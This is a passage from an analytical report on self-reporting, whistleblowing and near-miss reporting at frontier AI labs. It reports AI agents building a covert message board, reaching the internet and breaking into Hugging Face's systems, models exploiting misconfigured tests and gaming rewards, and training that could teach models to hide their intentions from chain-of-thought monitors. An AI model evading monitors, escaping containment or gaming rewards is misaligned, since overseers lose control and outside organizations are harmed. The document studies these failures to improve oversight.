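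EPA's policy shows how such doubts arise. As Pfaff and Sanchirico note, it is a guideline for officials and contains no enforceable promise of a lower fine. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag" that called for more scrutiny. Inspectors they spoke to disagreed with one another, and one said a firm that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others. The inspection data suggest that fears of extra scrutiny were mostly unfounded, but a firm deciding whether to disclose in 1997 didn't have that data.

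Unclear rules have a similar effect. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a survey in which, on average, 54% of chief compliance officers thought the US Justice Department's policies would make them more likely to disclose violations. Many did not clearly understand how the department decides how much credit to give. Compliance officers read such guidance for a living, so a programmer who skims an AI policy will probably be unsure too.

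An employer can make its promise more credible by writing the exact penalties into the policy. It should also avoid setting too short a deadline for reporting. EPA originally gave firms 10 days to disclose, and FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin* reports that 53 of the first 274 disclosures arrived late. EPA extended the limit to 21 days in 2000. Workers who miss a short deadline by a day no longer have a reason to report, and colleagues who hear about it may conclude that the offer was a trick.

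### People who report again and again

A worker could exploit the discount by using the forbidden tool every month and reporting it each time. Under Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, this gains the worker almost nothing, because ten reports at 9.9 each bring a total penalty of 99, compared with an expected 100 for ten unreported uses. The worker gains more if the employer sets the penalty for reported use well below *p* × *S*, the expected penalty for an unreported use, and gains most under immunity, where ten reports bring no penalty.

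EPA deals with this by excluding repeat violations, but that gives repeat offenders a reason to stay silent. In the example, a second-time offender would lose 100 by reporting and only 10, on average, by saying nothing. An employer could instead waive the penalty for a first report, set it at 5 for the second and at 9.9 from then on. The penalty for reporting would always be lower than the average penalty for staying silent, and a habitual user would soon face nearly the full deterrent.

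If that deterrent is too weak, the employer has to watch repeat offenders more closely, because raising only the penalty for reported breaches would stop them reporting. Increasing their chance of detection from 10% to 30% would let the employer raise that penalty to as much as 30. US regulators did something similar when they kept inspecting firms with poor records at the usual rate after a disclosure. The employer should say in advance how many reports of the same breach will lead to closer monitoring, so that nobody thinks the monitoring is a punishment for a first report.

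## What reporting channels AI labs offer their staff

Lighter punishment for people who report themselves works only if the employer puts it in writing and staff believe it. Since 2024, frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have written a good deal about how staff can report problems. Most of it concerns whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger caused by one's employer or colleagues rather than one's own mistakes.

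Staff who report their own conduct have different fears from those who report someone else's. Suppose a researcher at a lab learns that managers cut a safety test short to meet a launch date. She fears that they will punish her for reporting it, and a rule against retaliation addresses that fear. Now suppose an engineer gives an AI agent more access than the rules allow, and the agent overwrites a colleague's results. He fears the penalty for the breach itself, and the company can discipline him for that without breaking a promise not to retaliate for his report.

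### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after complaints about its agreements with staff. The Information reported that the company had required departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, a condition it later dropped. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders also complained that its non-disclosure agreements appeared to require permission before staff raised concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures.

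OpenAI (2026) replaced its original three-page policy with a 13-page version dated 12 January. The new version applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It protects former employees and job applicants only where EU law requires it.

OpenAI distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a workplace health and safety risk. Examples include fraud, harassment, bypassing access controls, mishandling restricted data and disclosing confidential information to outsiders. An AI safety concern is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in pre-launch testing, weak monitoring and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models.

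OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days. These deadlines don't apply to safety concerns, which get what OpenAI describes as a review rather than a formal investigation. The compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and they can refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. The researcher who reports the shortened test may learn only that the appropriate people approved it. This process is sensible for judgement calls, but it doesn't help someone who thinks those people are the problem.

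Retaliation means any adverse action against someone for using the policy, from dismissal to deliberate isolation. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Without such an exclusion, a single report would shield a poor performer indefinitely. But a manager who resents a report can also give the person who made it a worse performance review. OSHA's test for injury reports would help detect this, since the company could check whether colleagues with similar results who had not reported anything received similar reviews.

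### Reporting one's own breach at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy does not protect an engineer who reports his own breach from being disciplined for it. The policy prohibits adverse action taken "because you exercised your rights under this policy", but a penalty for giving an AI agent forbidden access would be for the breach rather than the report. In aviation terms, he has neither use immunity nor transactional immunity. The company may use his own account as evidence, and the investigator's findings go to a manager who decides on discipline. A colleague who reported the breach would have more protection than he does.

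One part of the policy resembles just culture. Breaking an OpenAI rule on the safe development, testing or use of AI counts as misconduct under that heading only if the breach is intentional or also breaks the law. A researcher who accidentally skips a step in a safety evaluation could therefore report it as a gap in testing without confessing to misconduct. The policy sets no such condition for its security examples, such as improper system access and mishandled data, and many mistakes with agents would fall under security.

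The engineer could use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI can ask questions through it without learning who is answering, and says it cannot see metadata that would identify a reporter. These exchanges resemble NASA's telephone calls to pilots. But access logs might identify the engineer anyway, and he would have nothing like the pilot's returned strip to prove that he made a report.

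### What the other labs publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July report card by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the whistleblowing policies of nine companies. The institute rated each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using survey answers from the companies and published documents, and gave no points where it had no information.

| Company | Public whistleblowing policy | What outsiders can learn | Score |
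|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, on one subject | How to report suspected breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No | Google's code of conduct lists channels and bans retaliation | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Process for misconduct and AI safety concerns | 5.4 |
| Meta | No | Code of conduct and harassment policy; staff can see a whistleblower policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | A statement that staff can warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety | 1.0 |
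| Alibaba Cloud | No | Code of ethics bans retaliation | 0.5 |
| Mistral | No | A statement that a policy and an anonymous channel exist | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | No | Nothing | 0.0 |

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only suspected noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Other misconduct falls under policies the company has not published, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit based in Germany that advises lab staff. Anonymous reports go through an outside company's platform to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Neither AIWI nor the Future of Life Institute mentions any protection for staff who report their own breach of the Responsible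 Scaling Policy.

Meta is developing a channel for staff to report catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework. Reports could be anonymous, and all of them would go to the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records the companies' own survey answers. xAI answered that its unpublished policy covered violations of the law, but it selected none of the options about AI safety.

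The scores for the top three companies are less reliable than they look. Google DeepMind's score depends mostly on survey answers that outsiders can't check. In 2025 the company said it acknowledged reports within seven days and gave a final outcome within 90, yet the 2026 index gave it zero for acknowledgement and 2 for timely feedback. The policy may have changed, or the institute may have wanted better evidence. The index also gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although the January policy describes it. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's.

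None of the index's 29 items covers whether a company protects people who report their own mistakes. One item gives credit for protecting "honest mistakes", but the phrase refers to reporting a concern that turns out to be wrong. A company could therefore score 10 on every item and still dismiss an engineer for a mistake he disclosed. Every company also scored zero for measuring how well its channel works, for example by tracking outcomes and cases of retaliation.

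### What AIWI recommended and what changed

In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 signatories asked the labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. Their appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, argued that tech workers often raise concerns internally first, so when internal channels fail, companies miss early warnings and the public stays uninformed. One company, which AIWI did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. Anthropic published its partial policy that December, and AIWI noted that it did so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator.

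AIWI had also reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and shared its criticisms with the company. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the January revision fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The revision gave the compliance team a central role previously held by OpenAI's lawyers, made AI safety concerns a separate category and added deadlines. OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already revising the policy, so the criticisms may not have caused these changes.

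OpenAI offered no appeal, and it was unclear how independent its compliance team was from executives. AIWI also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate creates no enforceable right unless the company explicitly grants one, and that US employment contracts usually allow dismissal at will. The engineer would struggle to enforce even a clear promise of immunity that appeared only in a policy document.

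### What the law protects

California protected many disclosures before it had a law on frontier AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) cites section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which bars retaliation against employees who report a violation of the law to a government agency or inside the company. The section doesn't cover reports of dangers that involve no violation. If a researcher discovered that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and no law prohibited building the model, section 1102.5 might not protect her from retaliation for reporting the danger.

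SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, explains that the law applies to developers who have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Staff responsible for assessing or managing risk may report that the company has broken the law, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the reporter every month. AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates in OpenAI's policy.

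A programmer without a safety role still has no protection under SB 53 for reporting a danger that breaks no law. But the Act makes a large developer's published safety framework legally binding, so section 1102.5 protects any California employee who reports a breach of it. A lab could therefore make a reporting promise harder to break by putting it in the framework. Failing to comply with the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which would go to the state rather than the employee.

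SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after someone gained access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The only one that doesn't is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, which is reportable unless it happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

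That provision covers only a small part of what a near-miss system would collect. The company would probably have to report an agent inside the lab that disguised its activity to evade monitoring, even if nobody was hurt. It probably would not have to report an agent that openly tried to copy the weights and was stopped by a firewall. Nor would it have to report an engineer who mistakenly gave the agent access to live systems and noticed in time. The 15-day reporting period begins when the company discovers the incident, so it does not begin while staff keep the incident hidden.

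Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summary covers the company's judgement of the risk rather than incidents from that quarter.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's law, but with more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. The Future of Life Institute cites California's and Illinois's laws, but not New York's, for their protection of staff disclosures. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, uses the same terms as California's law for protected disclosures and the anonymous channel. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of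 large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the audits cover reporting channels, auditors could check whether they work.

In the EU, AI labs are covered by the AI Act and a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed but Meta has not. Signatories must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and include a root cause analysis. They also promise not to retaliate against staff who inform the authorities about systemic risks. According to the timetable Kodama and Chen gave in January, enforcement by the Commission and protection under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive both began in August 2026. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, so much internal use is probably not covered.

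Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some Democratic support, but it had not become law by January 2026, according to AIWI. Transformer had called quick passage unlikely because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI. A policy analyst told Transformer that a law modelled on conventional whistleblower protections might not cover people who warn of catastrophic risks when no existing law has been broken.

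| Law | Status in December 2026 | Staff disclosures | Near misses | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Protected for risk staff, with an anonymous channel | Only deception that subverts the developer's controls | Regular summaries of assessed risk |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Not among the laws the Future of Life Institute cites | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
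| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Same terms as California | Probably as in California | Staff may disclose dangers from any company activity |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforcement due from August 2026 | Protected | Only security breaches that cause no further harm | Largely excluded before release |
| Federal whistleblower bill | Not law by January 2026 | Would protect them | No duty to report | No duty to report |

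None of these provisions gives people immunity for a breach they report. The provisions restrict how an employer treats a disclosure, and they require companies, not individual employees, to report incidents. A company that receives the engineer's report may have to disclose the incident to the state, so it can't truthfully promise him that the matter will stay inside the company.

### How staff have used the channels

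Outsiders know very little about how many reports the internal channels receive. Anthropic informally gave some figures in a review with METR, according to AIWI, but no lab regularly publishes such figures. More is known about staff who raised concerns elsewhere. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. Most went to journalists. In one case, former employees told the Washington Post that safety teams at X and xAI had repeatedly warned management that their AI tools could produce sexual images of children.

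These cases can't show how often internal reporting fails, because a concern that a company fixes quietly never reaches the press. The Transformer journalist, who has worked with many whistleblowers, observed that nearly all of them had first tried an official channel without success. But journalists mostly meet people whose internal reports failed.

AIWI also warns staff that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, involved people who had first reported internally. But 75% of the people in successful SEC cases in 2021 had also reported internally first, so internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if both routes were equally safe. The remaining gap suggests that reporting internally carries some additional risk, partly because an employer can't punish someone for going to the regulator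 if it doesn't know they did.

According to AIWI, The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents to help find leakers. The team gave it news articles to identify who had known the leaked information. An employee who hears this may doubt that the Integrity Line is anonymous, even if OpenAI never uses the tool on reports made there.

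The Future of Life Institute's record of retaliation claims is short and hard to interpret:

- At Google, an AI engineer has claimed in a UK employment tribunal that the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account.
- At OpenAI, the company dismissed an executive in January who had opposed a planned erotica feature, citing sexual discrimination. The sequence of events doesn't show which was the reason.
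- At Meta, an arbitration ruling bars the former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir about the company, with fines of $50,000 per breach.

The institute found no public reports of retaliation at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Anthropic has publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, so the lack of reports there is some evidence that it has not retaliated. At companies with no published channel, a lack of reports could equally mean that nobody has dared to complain, as it did in the British minister's file of near-collision reports.

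### The departures of autumn 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years in total, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon considered the safety work inadequate under the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

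Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The exchange suggests that senior staff there can criticize the company openly. It also shows a limit of reporting channels, which are most useful for telling leaders something they don't know. Anthropic's leaders already knew about the risk that troubled Coxon, who disagreed with their decision to continue.

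Three weeks later OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a blog's summary of the press coverage. OpenAI stated that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It did not disclose what the information was or who received it, and the coverage included no statement from the researchers. It is unknown whether they had tried an internal channel first.

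OpenAI's policy would not have protected such a disclosure, whatever its motive. It protects reports to government authorities and lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil society groups. OpenAI answered that its policy fully protected these disclosures, but its added note mentioned only government agencies. The institute's 2026 index gave OpenAI zero for protecting reports about AI risk to outside safety bodies. A company has good reasons to guard its secrets, which an outside group may not be able to keep. But safety staff who see three colleagues lose their jobs may also become more cautious about permitted disclosures, just as retail workers avoided reporting injuries that were exempt from drug testing.

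David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public two days after the dismissals. He had worked there for three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his criticism that OpenAI learns by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. The press reported no link between his resignation and the dismissals.

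OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson had complained about the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI's reporting policy had by then been public for two years, and for nearly nine months it had been the most detailed of any frontier lab's, by AIWI's assessment. Hospitals that adopted just culture likewise showed no better scores for non-punitive response or frequency of reporting.

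## Would a confidential near-miss system work inside an AI lab?

No frontier lab has published a reporting policy that promises to protect engineers who report their own close calls. Several proposals would bring NASA's model to AI developers. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually frank accounts of their failures that let readers check how well that model would fit.

### What a near miss looks like in a lab

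The best-documented example is a training run with a forbidden setting. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and labs read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If training also scores that reasoning, the model may learn to keep its intentions out of it, so labs try to hide the chain of thought from the scoring system. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research reports in its critique *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to scoring in around 8% of training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The same fault had affected two other models without anyone noticing, and Anthropic had already made a separate error of the same kind. OpenAI made the mistake too, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating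 the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

These errors hurt nobody outside the labs, but they may have weakened a safety check, so a strict reader could call them incidents. An engineer shouldn't have to decide whether an error counts as an incident before reporting it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a clearer near miss. The company searched its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured test environments that its models had made use of, without compromising any outside system. A similar mistake in another organization's test environment, which had an open internet connection, did let Anthropic's models gain unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents.

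Labs rarely publish examples of skipped evaluations. In the nearest case, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it requires. Its August risk report includes a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the blogger thezvi, lists this case among the company's disclosed failures.

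### The argument from aviation

The case for copying NASA's system in a lab rests on five premises:

1. Frontline staff see hazards before managers do.
2. They keep quiet because they fear punishment.
3. A neutral recipient removes that fear.
4. Many reports together reveal patterns that a single report doesn't.
5. Somebody who can fix the hazard acts on what the reports reveal.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine US industries. They consider NASA's system the gold standard for voluntary reporting but doubt it suits AI. They focus mainly on harm from AI products across society, so some of their objections apply less to a smaller scheme for one lab's own staff.

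### Whether staff see hazards and keep quiet

In the summer's most serious case, frontline staff saw the hazard first. During May and June, OpenAI was training research models whose agents were supposed to work alone and offline. The agents found that they could leave files for one another in a shared software store, which became an improvised message board, and that they could reach the internet through the same store. An internal team observed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on 27 June on-call staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to the message board but decided that the evaluation could continue.

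In early July the store crashed, and the security team rebuilt it. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The evaluations resumed, and within days the agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warning signs. It doesn't mention staff being afraid to report, though a company's own account probably wouldn't. A promise of immunity would have done little if the team in May didn't see its observation as something to report, which was the usual reason harm went unreported in US hospitals. A short list of events that staff must always report, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed environment, might have helped more.

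Some staff speak up and nothing changes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists a New York Times article headlined "OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security". A headline is thin evidence, but if this one is accurate, those employees needed someone to act on their warnings more than they needed a confidential channel.

Staff also can't report an incident that nobody noticed. Anthropic discovered a January incident in August, after scanning 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The chain-of-thought error could have been found with much less work. Redwood Research suggested inspecting 100 random samples of what the scoring system received. If 8% of samples contained the fault, this check would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing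 it. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching Anthropic's earlier error, which affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples.

Monitoring and audits should therefore come first for anything that leaves a record. OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitors, which were not running on these evaluations, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. A confidential channel is more useful for what monitors can't record, such as a reviewer's reason for dismissing a warning or a manager's hint that a test could wait until after the launch.

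### Protecting a name in a small organization

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once reported himself to NASA for flying through a corner of controlled airspace. Another radio call had blocked part of his instruction, and he thought he had clearance. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* he says he filed the report because NASA was a public institution with no power to punish him and no interest in assigning blame.

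NASA can also hide one pilot among a great many more easily than a lab can hide one engineer. Suppose a lab has 2,000 technical staff, and a report with the name removed describes an agent that nearly deleted the records of a particular evaluation. Perhaps 30 people work with those records, and four of them ran agents on that storage system that week. Anyone with the access logs could find the reporter in minutes. So besides removing names, the lab would have to forbid managers and security staff from using logs to identify reporters, and the recipient would have to delay its summaries and combine similar cases. OpenAI has reportedly used an internal tool to find leakers, so a promise not to identify reporters would be harder to believe there.

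A neutral recipient doesn't guarantee participation either. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, as Wei and Heim note, and some of them left because they thought it was ineffective.

Unlike pilots, AI engineers don't need a licence to work, so their employer controls the penalty they are most likely to face and can grant immunity from it without a new law. It can't grant immunity from lawsuits or a regulator's action against the company. When the Department of Veterans Affairs copied NASA's system for its hospitals, a federal statute protected the data from legal discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* credits that protection with helping the system grow. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said similar protection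 would make them more likely to report.

AI companies have a further reason to be wary of a near-miss channel. Legal reporting deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident, so a channel that works well can create duties the company would not otherwise have had. Most near misses fall below the legal thresholds, but a lab's lawyers may still prefer that nobody write them down. Companies would want immunity, but that seems politically unlikely. A reader who replied to Accascina thought lawmakers would find it hard to offer, given the recent run of containment failures.

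### Whether there are enough reports to show a pattern

NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year. A lab with 3,000 technical staff would receive 300 if one in ten people filed one report a year. If those covered 60 kinds of failure, there would be an average of five reports of each, too few for statistics. But the lab could investigate all 300 individually, and a single good description of a faulty permission system can be enough to fix it.

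Near misses may also be more common than the published cases suggest. Wei and Heim cite a health care estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody knows the ratio for AI labs, where agents can repeat the same mistake thousands of times a day.

Patterns are easier to see across several companies than within one. Anthropic and OpenAI both exposed their models' chain of thought to scoring. Fortune (2026) observed that their accounts of what went wrong when agents attacked real systems are also similar. Both companies point to flaws in the environments where they train models by trial and error. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to investigate, and it found three break-ins of its own. United Airlines' warning, which never reached TWA's crew in 1974, could have worked in the same way. Anthropic also used details OpenAI shared to design simulations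 for testing its models.

That exchange happened only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. If OpenAI had told its rivals in late May that agents were using a software store to get online, those labs might have checked their own test environments weeks earlier. But OpenAI had little reason to tell them, because a lab that shares a near miss embarrasses itself and may reveal something about its methods, while its rivals benefit. Wei and Heim think this competition could discourage voluntary reporting. The small number of frontier labs partly offsets the problem, because six companies can track who contributes and who only listens far more easily than 800 railroads can.

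### Whether anyone can act

A lab has an advantage here over NASA, which doesn't monitor or demand corrective action, so that it can remain neutral. A lab owns the faulty system and can often fix it the same day. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing the model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and reinstated those only after staff had fixed them.

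The people who can stop a training run also lose time when they stop it. OpenAI now has clearer rules on who must respond to a concern, who can halt a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe automated alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A lab could treat serious reports from staff the same way. Others would then have had to show that the message board was safe in May, instead of the team having to persuade them that it was dangerous.

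### Theft, leaks and deliberate evasion

Some conduct calls for detection and punishment. Someone who copies a model's weights to sell them will not report it through a near-miss channel. The research on security rules found that deterrence explains malicious acts better than well-meant ones, so penalties probably do more good here than with ordinary AI misuse. Prevention matters even more, because the lab can't recover the weights once a competitor or a foreign government has them. Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

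Leaks are harder to handle because the same person may both warn and leak. After a hacker broke into OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there on preventing serious harm from AI, sent its board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that he said OpenAI later fired him for leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. Colleagues couldn't know which account to believe. A lab can reduce this doubt by stating that using the channel never counts as a leak, and by having people who didn't handle the warning judge any later accusation.

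The hardest case is an engineer who switches off a monitor to finish a run before a deadline. Full immunity would let anyone willing to confess take that shortcut without penalty. A severe penalty would encourage the engineer to say nothing about a gap in monitoring that a misbehaving agent could exploit. Redwood Research warns that the period in which such failures are mostly embarrassing rather than catastrophic is ending, so losing either deterrence or information would do more harm. The better response is to reduce the penalty for prompt disclosure and remove the engineer's power to change monitoring settings. Accidental errors deserve full protection because a threat would have prevented few of them.

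### Proposals for AI developers

Most proposals concern companies reporting to outsiders rather than employees reporting to anyone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends collecting reports of problems from developers and users after a product's release and cites NASA's system as an example of confidentiality. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a proposal for a voluntary federal hub partly inspired by the same system. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal to separate incident reporting from liability under the EU AI Act and create independent investigators. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would instead legally require companies to report, so that governments can counter threats to national security.

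Compulsory reporting can work for serious harm. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to notify state attorneys general of data breaches reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. The same research found that where breaches of encrypted data were exempt, companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, has an exemption that could cause similar trouble. It would make companies report a short list of severe events, but only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Its sponsors cite the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, yet that breach began in a structured test.

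*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes compulsory reports to governments from voluntary sharing and treats near misses as voluntary. The Forum's members would have to file any compulsory reports, so they benefit from defining that category narrowly. But the distinction is sound, since Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems in other industries also tend to be voluntary. They add that systems rarely both encourage learning and hold companies responsible, because those who expect fines won't report.

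### One report, four recipients

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to clear old files from shared storage. She gives it her own access rights because a restricted account would take a week to arrange. The agent's deletion list includes the only records of a test of whether an unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. An unrelated error stops the job, and she notices the list in the log. No files are lost, but she has broken an access rule.

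| Recipient | Who would know her name | Power to fix the problem | Who would learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety staff | Colleagues, and probably her manager | Direct, or one call away | Her lab |
| Company office outside her reporting line | One or two people | Through senior executives or the board | Her lab |
| Industry body | Nobody there, if the company files the report | None | Member companies |
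| Government or independent body | A few analysts | None, unless it is a regulator | Potentially every developer |

**Internal safety staff.** She messages the safety team, which understands at once why the records matter and makes them impossible to delete by evening. The next day it finds 11 other agents with similar rights. No other design would work as fast. But the team relies on those records and may be angry, her manager will probably hear about it, and the team may lack the authority to promise that she won't be disciplined. If she expects trouble, she can restore the settings and tell nobody.

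**Company office.** She reports to an office that answers to a board committee and has its own technical analyst. The analyst calls her, learns about the week-long wait for restricted accounts, and sends the infrastructure team a description without her name. The team has two days to protect the records and a month to shorten the wait. If it misses the deadline, the board committee hears about it. The lab's written policy protects her from punishment for breaking the access rule because she reported it promptly and did not intend to delete anything.

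The weak points are the access logs and the fact that the company pays the office's staff. Airlines' own programs usually involve a union, but AI companies have almost no unions, as Wei and Heim point out. Engineers could instead elect someone to help run the office and check that it keeps its promises.

The Frontier Model Forum's member companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They can use this information only for safety and security. The forum reports that the sharing has led to concrete improvements but publishes no examples that outsiders could check. An agent with excessive permissions doesn't fit the agreement's categories well, because the flaw is in how the lab set up the account, not in the model.

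A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would fit better. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential exchange for AI security incidents and near misses, and names NASA's system as a precedent. Members would report incidents within four business days and publish a preliminary account within 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists incidents such as unauthorized access to another organization's systems and breaches of confidential information. The engineer's case is neither, so her lab would share it only as a near miss. OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance behind the proposal.

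Her company would decide whether to send the report to either body, so she would still need an internal channel first. The benefit would go to other labs, which could check their own agents' permissions. Accascina objects that SAFE has no public, non-commercial recipient like NASA and admits governments only as observers. He proposes keeping reports confidential but making lessons public by default, so that developers outside the membership don't repeat mistakes the members already understand.

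**Government or independent body.** She files directly with an outside organization, as a pilot would. Its analysts notice that three other labs have had similar near misses and alert all of them. This design is the best at finding patterns and the only one that helps if her own company would ignore her. But the outside body can't protect the records that evening, and her employer may treat the report as a disclosure of confidential information. The report also shows where the lab keeps sensitive records and how an agent could reach them. Connell wrote that NASA had a similar problem with reports about aviation security after the September 2001 attacks, and proposed a separate system for them with stronger protections.

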